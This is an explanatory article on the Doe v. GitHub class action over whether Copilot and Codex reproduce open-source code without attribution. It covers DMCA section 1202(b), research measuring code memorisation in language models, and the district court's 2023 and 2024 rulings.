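# Doe v. GitHub and the claim that Copilot and Codex reproduce licensed code

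## Copilot, Codex and the lawsuit of November 2022

*Doe v. GitHub* is a class action over GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex, two tools that write code in response to what a programmer types. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, is the world's largest host of open-source software, which is software whose source code is public. OpenAI trained the model behind both tools on that code. In November 2022 anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the tools reproduce open-source code without the author's name, copyright notice and licence text, which the licences require. Their main claim rests on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which restricts removing such information from copyrighted works. On 16 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of that claim.

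### How the tools complete code

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. To train a model on code, engineers have it predict each token in existing files from the ones before, and adjust its numerical parameters slightly each time so that the correct token becomes more probable. After billions of lines, the parameters reflect many regularities, for instance that a function named `isEven` usually returns true or false. When a programmer uses Copilot, the editor sends the code typed so far to Microsoft's servers as a prompt. The model picks a likely next token, appends it, and repeats until the suggestion is complete.

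This procedure can reproduce a file from the training data without looking up a stored copy. If the same passage occurs hundreds of times in the training data, the most probable continuation of its first line is its second line, and so on to the end. Researchers use the term memorisation for a trained model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data. The output may be a verbatim copy, which matches the original exactly apart from spacing, or a near-verbatim copy, which differs only in small details such as variable names or comments. The two sides in the lawsuit made claims that can both be true. The defendants maintained that the models keep no copies of their training material, and the plaintiffs replied that the output is often a near-identical reproduction of it.

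OpenAI developed Codex from GPT-3, its general-purpose language model, after researchers noticed that GPT-3 could write software. GitHub and OpenAI built Copilot on a modified version of Codex. GitHub released Copilot as a limited preview on 29 June 2021, and OpenAI released Codex as a separate product that August. GitHub opened Copilot to paying subscribers in June 2022 at $10 a month.

OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a coding agent, sold since 2025, that takes on a whole task, edits files and runs tests. The lawsuit concerns the 2021 model and predates the agent by more than two years. In the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Circuit Judge Eric Miller (2026) describes Codex as a tool that "works autonomously to draft code", which would fit the agent at least as well as the model.

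### What an attribution licence demands

Programmers who put code on GitHub keep the copyright in it. A licence is the author's permission for others to use the code, usually on conditions. Suppose a programmer publishes this file under the MIT License, one of the shortest and most popular:

```
// Copyright (c) 2020 Jane Roe
// MIT License: full text in LICENSE
function clamp(x, low, high) {
  return Math.min(Math.max(x, low), high);
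}
```

Anyone may copy the function, change it, or sell a product that contains it, without paying or asking. In return, the copyright notice and the permission text "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A company that pastes `clamp` into its app should therefore include Jane Roe's notice and the licence text. A programmer who receives the bare function from Copilot has no way of knowing about this duty. The licence does not define "substantial portion", and whether the duty applies to a three-line suggestion may depend on how that term is read.

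When a user creates a repository (a project's folder on GitHub), the site offers thirteen licences. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2023), eleven of them require any copy or derivative work to include attribution to the owner, a copyright notice and the licence terms. These eleven include the MIT, Apache and BSD licences and the GNU General Public License (GPL) family. The other two waive the author's rights.

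### Section 1202(b), element by element

Congress passed the DMCA in 1998, when the internet had made exact copies nearly free. In *Beyond Infringement*, a note in the *Stanford Law Review*, Bersh (2026) explains the worry behind section 1202, which is that once a work circulates without its identifying information, later users cannot tell what uses the author permits. This information, called copyright management information (CMI) in the statute, covers a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and its terms of use. Both comment lines at the top of Jane Roe's file are CMI.

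The text in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1202* prohibits three acts by anyone who lacks the authority of the copyright owner or the law:

1. intentionally removing or altering CMI;
2. distributing CMI, or importing it for distribution, while knowing that someone has removed or altered it without authority;
3. distributing, importing for distribution or publicly performing works or copies of works, while knowing that someone has removed or altered CMI without authority.

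A closing clause (also in Justia's *2013 US Code*, 2013) adds a second mental element to all three. The person must know, or in a civil suit have reasonable grounds to know, that the act "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". A plaintiff must therefore prove the defendant's state of mind about both the CMI and the infringement that its absence leads to.

The paragraphs are easy to apply to a human copyist. Someone who deletes Jane Roe's two lines and posts the function as original work, aware that others will now copy it without credit, violates paragraph (1) and then paragraph (3). Someone who puts a false name in the notice and passes the file on also comes under paragraph (2), because they are distributing the altered notice itself. Someone who loses the header by accident violates none of the paragraphs. They are harder to apply to a language model, because it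 generates the function as new text, token by token, and that text never had a header to delete. The Ninth Circuit eventually decided the claim on whether leaving the notice out amounts to "removing" it.

Statutory damages, which a plaintiff can elect without proving a loss, run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

### Quake III and the sparse matrices

Programmers had been posting examples of copied code for more than a year before anyone sued. The most famous appeared in July 2021, within days of Copilot's preview, and involved a routine from the 1999 video game Quake III. The routine quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number, which games use to compute lighting and angles. The programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording in which Copilot, given the opening of the function, wrote out the rest, including a swear word from the original comments. Copilot then added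 a notice for the wrong licence, although the code was released under version 2 of the GPL.

That recording showed that Copilot could emit a verbatim copy. It is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the routine is famous and appears in many repositories, and models are most likely to memorise code that is repeated so widely.

In October 2022, Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University who writes libraries for sparse matrices (tables of numbers that are mostly zeros), reported on Twitter that Copilot had reproduced code from one of them. The prompt "sparse matrix transpose, cs_" produced the `cs_transpose` function from the CSparse library, without attribution or its licence, the GNU Lesser General Public License. Davis also reported having switched on the duplicate filter, the Copilot setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. The prompt pointed strongly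 to Davis's code, because `cs_` is the prefix of the library's own function names. But the model still had to be able to reproduce the function, which was specialist numerical code and far less famous than the Quake routine.

### The complaint

The court stamped the first *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the Joseph Saveri Law Firm wrote with the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, on 3 November 2022. The docket entry at Law360's *DOE 1 et al v. GitHub, Inc. et al* (2022) has the same date, as does Butterick's announcement, *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (2022). The date in some later filings differs from the docket. It is 21 November in the plaintiffs' 2024 petition to the Ninth Circuit and 7 December on the cover of the motion to dismiss by GitHub and Microsoft (2023).

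The plaintiffs in this first suit were J. Doe 1, of California, and J. Doe 2, of Illinois. A week later, on 10 November, Does 3 and 4, of Idaho and South Carolina, filed a second *Class Action Complaint* (2022) through the Joseph Saveri Law Firm. The court consolidated the cases, and the parties agreed to treat the second complaint as the operative one. All four Does had published code on GitHub under at least one of the eleven licences. They proposed to represent everyone in the United States who owned a copyright in a work, offered it under one of those licences, and kept it in a public GitHub repository at any time since January 2015. The defendants were GitHub, Microsoft and six OpenAI entities.

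The complaint had twelve counts. The first alleged that the defendants violated the DMCA, and the second alleged that they breached the open-source licences, on the theory that they accepted each licence as a contract when they used the code. The others included fraud, unfair competition, breach of GitHub's own policies and mishandling of personal data. Only three claims were left by the time of the appeal, one under the DMCA and two for breach of contract.

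The plaintiffs make two versions of the DMCA claim in the complaint. Under the output theory, the tools violate section 1202(b) when they emit licensed code without its copyright management information (CMI). Under the input theory, the defendants violated it earlier, by removing CMI from code when they prepared or used the code for training. Most of the complaint's factual detail concerns outputs.

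The plaintiffs also had to show intent, and they pointed to a change in Copilot's behaviour. In 2021 it sometimes printed licence text. GitHub had reported that Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the GPL, which had appeared some 700,000 times in its training data. By late 2022 this had largely stopped, and the plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had altered Copilot to withhold such notices. GitHub's explanation was that Copilot now required a minimum amount of content in a file before it would suggest anything. Bersh gives a reason to doubt that the early notices were reliable. A licence in a model's output is typically a prediction of what text tends to appear in that spot, unconnected to the code beside it. The wrong licence that Copilot gave the Quake routine supports this.

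### Why the plaintiffs did not plead infringement

The lawsuit did not claim copyright infringement, although Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Github Face Copyright Suit Over Coding Tool* (2022) said it did. The omission looks deliberate, but the plaintiffs gave only part of the reason for it.

Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, asserted in 2021 that training on public data is fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. The Stack's *Microsoft GitHub sued over Copilot* reproduces his post. The plaintiffs answered in the complaint that fair use is a defence only to infringement, not to DMCA or contract claims. The law was less certain than they claimed. Bersh finds that courts have generally not recognised the defence under section 1202 of the DMCA, but cites a 2025 ruling in a case against Meta in which a judge held that fair use does defeat such a claim.

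Bersh lists further differences that would have appealed to these plaintiffs. Section 1202 does not require owners to register a copyright before suing, as they must for infringement. This may have mattered more than fair use to a class of possibly millions of GitHub users, few of whom are likely to have registered anything. Damages under section 1202 also accrue per violation, rather than per work as they do for infringement. A disadvantage of section 1202 is its double knowledge requirement, since direct infringement requires no proof of intent.

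The law firm Skadden offers another explanation in *Ruling on Motion To Dismiss Sheds Light on Intellectual Property Issues* (2023): open-source licences generally do not restrict how people use the code, so the plaintiffs could not call training on it an infringing use. This is plausible for training. GitHub also had a second defence there, because its terms of service let it store, copy and analyse what users upload, and GitHub and Microsoft argued that those terms ruled out any contract claim over training. But Skadden's point does not apply to the outputs. A US appeals court had held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that copying open-source code in breach of an attribution condition can be infringement. The plaintiffs could have tried that argument but chose section 1202 instead.

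### The textbook examples

To show copying, the plaintiffs typed the first line of a simple JavaScript function, `function isEven(n) {`, into Copilot and Codex. Codex returned a roundabout solution that keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0 or 1. It also added unrequested lines that test the function on 50, 75 and −1 and note the expected answers, giving "??" for −1.

The question marks reveal the source, an exercise in Marijn Haverbeke's textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, where they mark the place for the reader's answer. Nobody writing the function independently would include them. The plaintiffs acknowledged that many copies of the exercise are on GitHub, where readers of the book store their homework, so Codex's training data probably contained it many times.

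The Copilot examples are much weaker. For the same prompt, Copilot returned one line, `return n % 2 === 0;`, which checks whether division by 2 leaves a remainder. The plaintiffs traced it to an online tutorial, *Mastering JS*, but this is how programmers normally test for even numbers. For `isPrime`, Copilot produced a loop that tries every possible divisor below the number, identical to a function in the textbook *Think JavaScript*. The plaintiffs remarked that the loop contains a common beginner's error, since it only needs to go up to the square root. The error being common rather weakens their argument, because many programmers make it. None of the three samples was the Does' own code, which hurt their case in the district court's first ruling.

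### Nine billion dollars

The complaint has two damages estimates, both built on the 1.2 million users that Copilot had in June 2022. The lower one, which also appears in the 3 November version that HackerNoon's *Copilot was launched despite a tendency to produce unlawful outputs* reprints, supposes that 1% of users each received one unlawful suggestion:

1,200,000 × 1% × 3 = 36,000 violations

At $2,500 to $25,000 each, that makes $90 million to $900 million. The higher estimate is in a footnote to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's complaint of 10 November and supposes one unlawful suggestion for every user:

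1,200,000 × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion

This is the figure that people remember, and it uses the statutory minimum. At the maximum the same count would come to $90 billion.

The factor of three reflects the plaintiffs' legal argument that a suggestion without attribution, a copyright notice or licence terms counts as three violations, one for each omission. Section 1202(b) does not divide the act that way, and a court could as easily count each suggestion as one violation, which would cut the total to $3 billion.

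The number of unlawful suggestions is also an assumption. The plaintiffs quoted GitHub's finding that about 1% of suggestions may contain a snippet of more than roughly 150 characters that matches the training code, but their lower estimate applied the 1% to users instead of suggestions. If 1% of suggestions matched at random, someone who saw 300 suggestions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one match, so even the higher estimate looks modest by that measure. But a match is not necessarily a violation, because the matching code may not be under a licence that requires attribution, or may be so common that it has no identifiable author. The plaintiffs would also have to prove both kinds of knowledge.

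## How often Copilot repeats its training code: measurements since 2021

GitHub first measured Copilot's copying before the public preview and found a rate of 0.1% or 0.01%, depending on what counts as copying. The plaintiffs quoted 1%. Researchers outside GitHub have since reported rates between zero and 57% for code models, but they mostly tested models other than Copilot, and under very different conditions.

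### Ziegler's 41 recitations

In *Research recitation* (2021), Albert Ziegler of GitHub examined Copilot's suggestions to nearly 300 employees who used it in their daily work during an internal trial. Ziegler kept only the 453,780 Python suggestions made up to 7 May 2021, which were spread over 396 user weeks (a user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code).

A program then compared each suggestion with the training code and kept those that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with it, or roughly six average lines. Brackets and punctuation marks each counted as a word, and spacing did not count. If the overlap ran back into code that the user had already typed, that code also counted towards the 60, because Copilot might have helped to write it. This left 473 suggestions.

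Many of the 473 cases were near-repeats, which arise when a developer types one more line and Copilot offers much the same suggestion again. Removing them left 185. Ziegler and colleagues sorted these by hand and set aside 144 that did not look like quotation: long repetitive strings, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. The remaining 41 had some specific overlap with existing code or comments, and Ziegler called them recitations.

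473 ÷ 453,780 = 0.10% of suggestions passed the filter

41 ÷ 453,780 = 0.009% were recitations

396 ÷ 41 = about one recitation every ten user weeks

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 7 to 13 weeks.

The count of 41 leaves out repeats. Ziegler also estimated that about 17% of everything the filter found would be recitations, which is about 80 of the 473 cases. A court that treated every suggestion as a separate violation would presumably use the higher figure. The sorting also required judgement, and the people doing it flagged doubts about 34 cases, a small share of the 473 but a large number compared with 41. Ziegler published the matching snippets so that others could sort them differently.

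All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files of public code, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. Copilot mostly recited code near the start of a file, before the programmer had written much that was specific to the project. One recitation came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which was online in several variations. Copilot later required a minimum amount of content in a file before making suggestions, which would have blocked some of the 41.

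The results may not carry over to other users. The testers worked at GitHub and Microsoft and probably spent most of their time on existing projects, whereas a student who starts one small program after another is in the situation where Copilot quoted most. Ziegler studied only one language and a model from before the public release. The program that searched for copies also missed some. Ziegler's example is a variation on the Zen of Python, a list of maxims that comes with the language and that most Python programmers would recognise.

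### The duplicate filter and code referencing

Ziegler proposed that Copilot tell users when it is quoting and from where. The duplicate filter is cruder because it only hides matching suggestions. According to an FAQ that GitHub updated in February 2024, the filter looks for "matches or near-matches" with public code on GitHub that are at least 65 lexemes long. A lexeme is a basic unit of code, such as a name or a bracket, and 65 of them average about 150 characters. The filter is optional, but GitHub promises to take on copyright responsibility for unmodified suggestions only if customers enable it.

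In August 2023 GitHub announced a private beta of code referencing, a feature close to what Ziegler had in mind. Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public code on GitHub, in 10 to 20 milliseconds. If it finds a match, it lists the repositories that contain the code and their licences. Users can still accept the suggestion, or they can have Copilot block all matches.

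Code referencing supplies some of the attribution that the plaintiffs say is missing. But GitHub found that matching code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences, so the programmer still has to work out whom to credit. Exact matching also misses lightly altered copies, such as a function with renamed variables. GitHub's FAQ does not define how similar code must be to count as a near-match.

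### From 0.1% to 1%

In 2021, GitHub's FAQ and OpenAI's paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, both put the frequency of copying at around 0.1%. That figure evidently comes from Ziegler's count of 473 out of 453,780, before anyone removed repeats or common code. By the time of the lawsuit, GitHub put the frequency at about 1% for matches of more than roughly 150 characters, and in 2023 and 2024 it said "less than 1%".

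| Duplication rate | Minimum length | Matching rule | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (Ziegler, after the automatic filter) | 60 "words" | Same sequence as in the training code, ignoring spacing | None |
| 0.009% (Ziegler, recitations) | 60 "words" | Same sequence as in the training code, ignoring spacing | Repeats, repetitive strings, standard lists, common methods |
| About 1%, later "less than 1%" (GitHub) | About 150 characters | A match with existing code, not defined further | None stated |

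GitHub was counting different things, so neither figure corrects the other. If Ziegler's "words" are about as long as GitHub's lexemes, 60 of them come to nearly 140 characters, so the difference in minimum length is small and can hardly explain a tenfold gap. A looser matching rule, a larger body of code to match against, or different languages, users and models might explain it. GitHub's announcement and FAQ don't give the counts needed to determine the cause, and "less than 1%" is compatible with 0.1%.

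People in Ziegler's trial each received about 1,150 suggestions a week. A programmer receiving that many would see about one match a week at a rate of 0.1%, and eleven or twelve at a rate of 1%.

### What researchers mean by memorisation

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the rest. With Jane Roe's file, they would enter the copyright notice and the line `function clamp(x, low, high) {` and see whether the model supplies the function's body. The body is so short that a good model might guess it without having seen the file, a problem that all of these tests have to address.

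Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give a precise definition. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if there is a string *p*, *k* tokens long, such that:

1. *p* followed by *s* appears in the training data;
2. the model produces exactly *s* when its prompt is *p* and it picks the most probable token at every step.

The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* calls this discoverable memorisation. Ziegler instead measured how often people come across copies in ordinary work. A model can have memorised a lot of training data but rarely reproduce it, because users seldom type the opening that would prompt a copy.

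Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text that includes open-source code. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens, about 127 characters on average, close to GitHub's 150.

Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of completed passages by 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile, but the share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. The largest model completed 33% of passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

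These percentages come from a sample in which the researchers deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so they do not show how much of the Pile the model had memorised. Carlini and colleagues used a random sample to estimate that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of it. To see how often a model could complete a passage by guessing, they ran the same test on GPT-2, an older family of models whose developers had not used the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages in the first sample, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

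Size does not reliably predict memorisation across model families, however. A 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. The researchers could not tell whether this was because OPT's developers had removed duplicates from their training data or because that data differed somewhat from the Pile.

The finding on prompt length seems to contradict Ziegler, who saw most quoting where there was little context, because the two studies used different kinds of context. Carlini and colleagues took their prompts from the memorised document, so every extra token identified it more closely. More context from a Copilot user's own half-written program usually makes a match with an existing file less likely. Carlini and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite Ziegler for the claim that Copilot's copying mostly follows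 long excerpts that closely resemble its training data. Ziegler emphasised nearly the reverse, and the difference matters because Carlini and colleagues' study later came before the district court.

### Tests on code models

Most of the evidence from outside GitHub that the original Codex memorised code is qualitative. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022) concluded that the model memorises code very well, and warned that when Codex repairs a bug, the correct version may have been in its training data. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023) recounts that Codex could solve some exercises from the programming site HackerRank without the full task description, and that when researchers changed an exercise slightly, Codex often gave the solution to the original.

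Open models allow better tests because researchers can search their training data. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each from CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters. It counted an output as memorised if it contained at least six consecutive lines copied verbatim from the training data. On average across several ways of prompting, 57% of outputs were memorised, compared with 43% for a version with 110 million parameters.

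Six lines is about the same length as Ziegler's 60 words, yet Ziegler's filter caught only 0.1% of suggestions. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers used CodeParrot. In their main experiment, they gave it only the marker that opens a text and let it write at length. That is even less context than in the nearly empty files where Copilot quoted most. CodeParrot often began with the kind of text that opens most files. Of 381 copied snippets they examined from this experiment, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, the lines that load other libraries. When they started from function definitions instead, as a programmer might, the copies contained more working code.

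Licence text is easy for code models to memorise. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) attributes this to how often licences appear in repositories.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues report another high figure, 47%, for the 16-billion-parameter version of a model called CodeGen. They took Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and picked 1,000 passages that a smaller CodeGen model could complete from a 100-token prompt. They then tested a range of models with 50-token prompts. Because the passages were already known to be extractable, the 47% is not an estimate of how much of its training data the model memorised. The test is more useful for comparing models and kinds of content. The smallest CodeGen model completed 10% of the passages. The largest reproduced 69% of those that held mainly data, such as tables of values, but only 44% of ordinary code, perhaps because a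 model cannot work out arbitrary values from general rules and has to memorise them.

### Commercial models and missing licences

*CodeIPPrompt* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) built prompts from licensed programs and found that every open model and commercial product it tested reproduced licensed code. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) argues that counting reproduced code is the wrong measure, since open-source licences permit reuse on conditions. It tested whether a model that copies code can also name the licence.

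For this they needed a standard that excludes coincidence. They took a model with public training data and had it complete 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 that it had never seen. The standard they arrived at requires all of the following:

- the original function has more than ten lines;
- it has a cyclomatic complexity (a count of the separate paths through the code) above 3;
- the model's version scores above 0.6 out of 1 for textual similarity;
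- the two have at least one identical comment.

Twenty-four completions met this standard in the first round and 33 more did in a second, all for functions in the training data. The researchers showed the 33 pairs from the second round to five developers and three lawyers, who on average ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

Xu and colleagues then gave 14 models the openings of 4,187 widely reused Python functions. The share of strikingly similar completions ranged from zero to 2.17%, with 1.12% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2.01% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The resemblance to GitHub's 1% is a coincidence, because these are shares of popular functions that the researchers picked, while GitHub's figure is a share of everything Copilot suggested. The standard for striking similarity also misses any copy that lacks an original comment.

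The licence results bear more directly on the lawsuit. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the licence of the code it had just copied, it was right for 85% of the 41 functions under permissive licences, such as Apache. It was wrong for all six under copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require derived software to carry the same licence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to identify any copyleft licences correctly, with two of five. The copyleft samples are very small, but the 85% suggests that a model can sometimes supply attribution if someone asks. A Copilot user accepting a suggestion in 2022 had no particular reason to ask.

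*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) tested ChatGPT on methods from copyleft projects. Given only a method's signature and descriptive comment, ChatGPT usually wrote code substantially different from the original. Its output was more similar when the prompt also included the rest of the class. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues' findings, since the extra context again came from the original code.

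### Newer models, rewritten code and agents

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, looks for copies that a text comparison cannot find. The researchers tested four open models, the largest being OLMo-3 with 32 billion parameters. They compared each model with an earlier version, or a close relative, that had not yet been trained on the code in question. A function counted as memorised only if the later model reproduced it and the earlier one did not.

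This comparison excludes much of the apparent memorisation. On one set of Python functions, the large OLMo-3 model produced near-verbatim copies of 1.6%, but the earlier version had already produced 1.2%, either by guessing or because it had been trained on similar code. Only 0.5% met the stricter test. Across all the models and languages, the rate was between 0.3% and 1.0%. The plaintiffs' one-line `isEven` example from Copilot would need a similar control before it could count as evidence of memorisation.

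Meeus and colleagues also had an AI coding agent run each original function and the model's version on the same inputs. They counted a function as memorised if the two versions differed in text but gave the same results at least 80% of the time. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met this definition. In one case a model reproduced hard-coded values for particular cities inside a completely restructured function. For the large OLMo-3 model, text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution tests flagged.

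It is unclear how much this matters legally. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, so a function that does the same job with different code may not be a copy. The later models were also trained on other new code, and some of the apparent memorisation may just reflect better programming ability.

None of these studies measures how often an agent copies when it writes whole files, and the commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. There is evidence that newer models still memorise code. Meeus and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects, after finding that frontier models reproduced the official fixes verbatim or nearly so. Because those fixes are well-known test material, this finding is weak evidence of how often models copy code in everyday work.

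The older results do not show whether that rate has risen or fallen. An agent often starts new files and writes at length, and both were associated with more copying in the earlier studies. When Yang and colleagues increased the length of each CodeParrot output from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the number of distinct copied snippets rose from 26,420 to 61,787. But an agent usually has a detailed task and the rest of the project in its prompt, and GitHub almost never saw matches when Copilot had that much context.

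## The district court rulings of 2023 and 2024

Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled three times on motions to dismiss the case. At that stage, neither side presents evidence. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiffs a valid claim. Tigar therefore made no finding about how much licensed code Copilot copies.

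### May 2023: a realistic danger

The defendants argued that the plaintiffs had no standing. A federal court can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered or faces a concrete injury, and a plaintiff has to show this separately for damages and for an injunction (a court order to stop doing something). In the first order, dated 11 May 2023, Tigar held that the four Does could not seek damages. None of their examples of copying, which were textbook functions, the Quake routine and Tim Davis's library, involved their own code. The plaintiffs also argued that Copilot might reproduce their code in future, but the Supreme Court had held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm cannot by itself support a claim for damages.

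A substantial risk can support an injunction. The plaintiffs had alleged that the defendants trained the tools on all public GitHub repositories, given examples of the tools reproducing well-known code, and quoted GitHub's figure of about 1%. Tigar concluded that this showed such a risk, a "realistic danger" of Copilot or Codex reproducing the plaintiffs' code.

Together with the other allegations, the 1% figure therefore helped the case continue, but only for the injunction. It is a poor measure of the risk to any one author because it is a share of all suggestions. In Ziegler's study for GitHub (2021), every recitation matched code that appeared in at least ten files. An obscure project that nobody has copied would presumably be at much lower risk than a famous one.

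In a similar objection, the defendants said the plaintiffs should have to explain what their code does, how often it appears on GitHub and how likely a user is to type a prompt that would produce it. Tigar thought this was too much to ask before the plaintiffs had seen any evidence, since only the defendants knew how the tools worked.

The claims under paragraphs (1) and (3) of section 1202(b) survived. The defendants had argued that their tools did not remove copyright management information (CMI) and that the plaintiffs were complaining of its "passive non-inclusion". Tigar wrote that this "semantic distinction is not meaningful". The plaintiffs had alleged that the defendants knew their training data was full of notices and then altered Copilot so that it stopped printing them. From this, Tigar inferred that the defendants could have designed the tools to remove CMI. That inference was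 generous, because the change GitHub had described, which required a file to have a minimum amount of content before Copilot made a suggestion, would block all suggestions in a nearly empty file, not just licences.

Tigar was also lenient about the defendants' state of mind. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), a case about software that stripped identifying data from photographs, the Ninth Circuit required specific evidence that the missing CMI would affect infringement. But the parties in *Stevens* had already gathered their evidence, and those in *Doe* had not. Tigar found it enough that GitHub regularly handled takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and so, according to the plaintiffs, knew that missing notices lead to infringement. The claim under paragraph (2) failed because the plaintiffs gave no specific facts about altered notices.

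The order largely did not address the input theory. The plaintiffs suggested in their briefs that training on their code had itself injured them, but Tigar declined to consider this injury because they had not alleged it in the complaint.

### Prompting Copilot with the plaintiffs' own files

To get damages back into the case, the plaintiffs needed examples of Copilot producing their own code. They amended the complaint, added a fifth plaintiff, Doe 5, and prompted Copilot with the openings of their own files, much as memorisation researchers would. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Petition for Permission to Appeal Order Certified Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* includes a later version of the complaint, with the same tests, in its appendix. The code is blacked out because it would identify the plaintiffs. Tigar had let them stay anonymous after their lawyers received emails wishing them dead.

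For Doe 2, the prompt was the first few lines of a file under the GNU General Public License. Copilot's continuation matched the original except for differences the plaintiffs called "cosmetic". They alleged that this arrangement of code exists in only one place on GitHub. For Doe 1, Copilot produced a modified version of the original code that kept the comments almost word for word but introduced mistakes.

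Doe 5's examples were two sets of software tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. For each set, the plaintiffs gave Copilot the full first test and the name of the second. In one set, Copilot returned the second test with a small change that didn't affect how the code worked. In the other, it allegedly returned "a verbatim copy of Doe 5's original code". When the plaintiffs accepted that suggestion and typed the name of the third test, Copilot returned the third test with only the line breaks changed.

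Doe 5's verbatim result is the closest match but not necessarily the best evidence of memorisation. Tests in the same file often follow a template, so a model given one test and the name of the next may be able to write the second even if it was not in the training data. A comparison with a model not trained on the file, like the one Meeus and colleagues later used, would help show whether Doe 5's test was memorised.

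If Doe 2's code really is distinctive, the result is harder to explain as a guess. Memorisation would also be surprising, since Carlini and colleagues found that the models they tested rarely memorise text that appears only once in the training data. The long prompt from the original file may have helped, or there may have been copies that the plaintiffs did not find.

### January 2024: standing for damages, but no DMCA claim

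The defendants objected that Does 1, 2 and 5 had manufactured their own injury by typing their code into Copilot. They also saw no reason to think a "real-world user" would enter such prompts. This is a serious objection to the tests as evidence of everyday copying, because someone who types the first lines of Doe 2's file is most likely Doe 2 or a person who already has the file and its licence.

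Tigar ruled that neither objection defeated standing in *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). People can sue over an injury they deliberately brought on themselves. One precedent was *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Supreme Court allowed a suit by a tester who had posed as a renter to expose racial discrimination. Asked whether real users would type such prompts, Tigar answered "Maybe so" but said that standing did not depend on it. The amount of damages was a separate question. It also did not matter that the plaintiffs had run their tests after the lawsuit began, because the amended complaint had replaced the original.

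Does 1, 2 and 5 could now seek damages as well as an injunction, but Does 3 and 4 could seek only an injunction because they still had no examples of their own code being reproduced.

Tigar signed the order on 3 January 2024, and the court filed the public version, which omits the details of the plaintiffs' code, on 22 January. Summaries such as the one by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, use the later date.

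Most of the remaining state-law claims failed because federal copyright law preempts (displaces) state claims that protect equivalent rights. These were the claims for interference with prospective economic relations, unjust enrichment and negligence, along with unfair competition to the extent that it rested on them. In May 2023, Tigar had agreed that state claims over unauthorised *use* of code, as opposed to copying, are not preempted. The plaintiffs then rewrote their unjust enrichment claim to be about training instead of outputs, but Tigar decided that it still principally concerned reproducing their code to make derivative works, which copyright law already covers.

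The larger loss was the section 1202(b) claim. The defendants again argued that the section applies only where CMI is missing from an identical copy of the work, a rule known as the identicality requirement. Tigar had not resolved this argument in May. The defendants quoted the plaintiffs' own description of Copilot's output: "often a verbatim copy, even more often it is a modification". The plaintiffs had written this because open-source licences also require attribution for modified code. But it was a damaging admission under an identicality requirement, and Tigar dismissed the claim.

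Tigar's reasoning has a gap because his analysis of section 1202(b) cites only the modified examples. The plaintiffs had also said in that sentence that output is "often" verbatim, and Tigar recorded Doe 5's alleged verbatim copy in the background section of the order. He may have thought that one test out of a longer file was not a copy of the work, but he did not give that reason in the order. The plaintiffs also made the point less clear in their next complaint, where they put Doe 5's example under a heading that calls it "Essentially Verbatim" but introduced it as showing "multiple modified copies".

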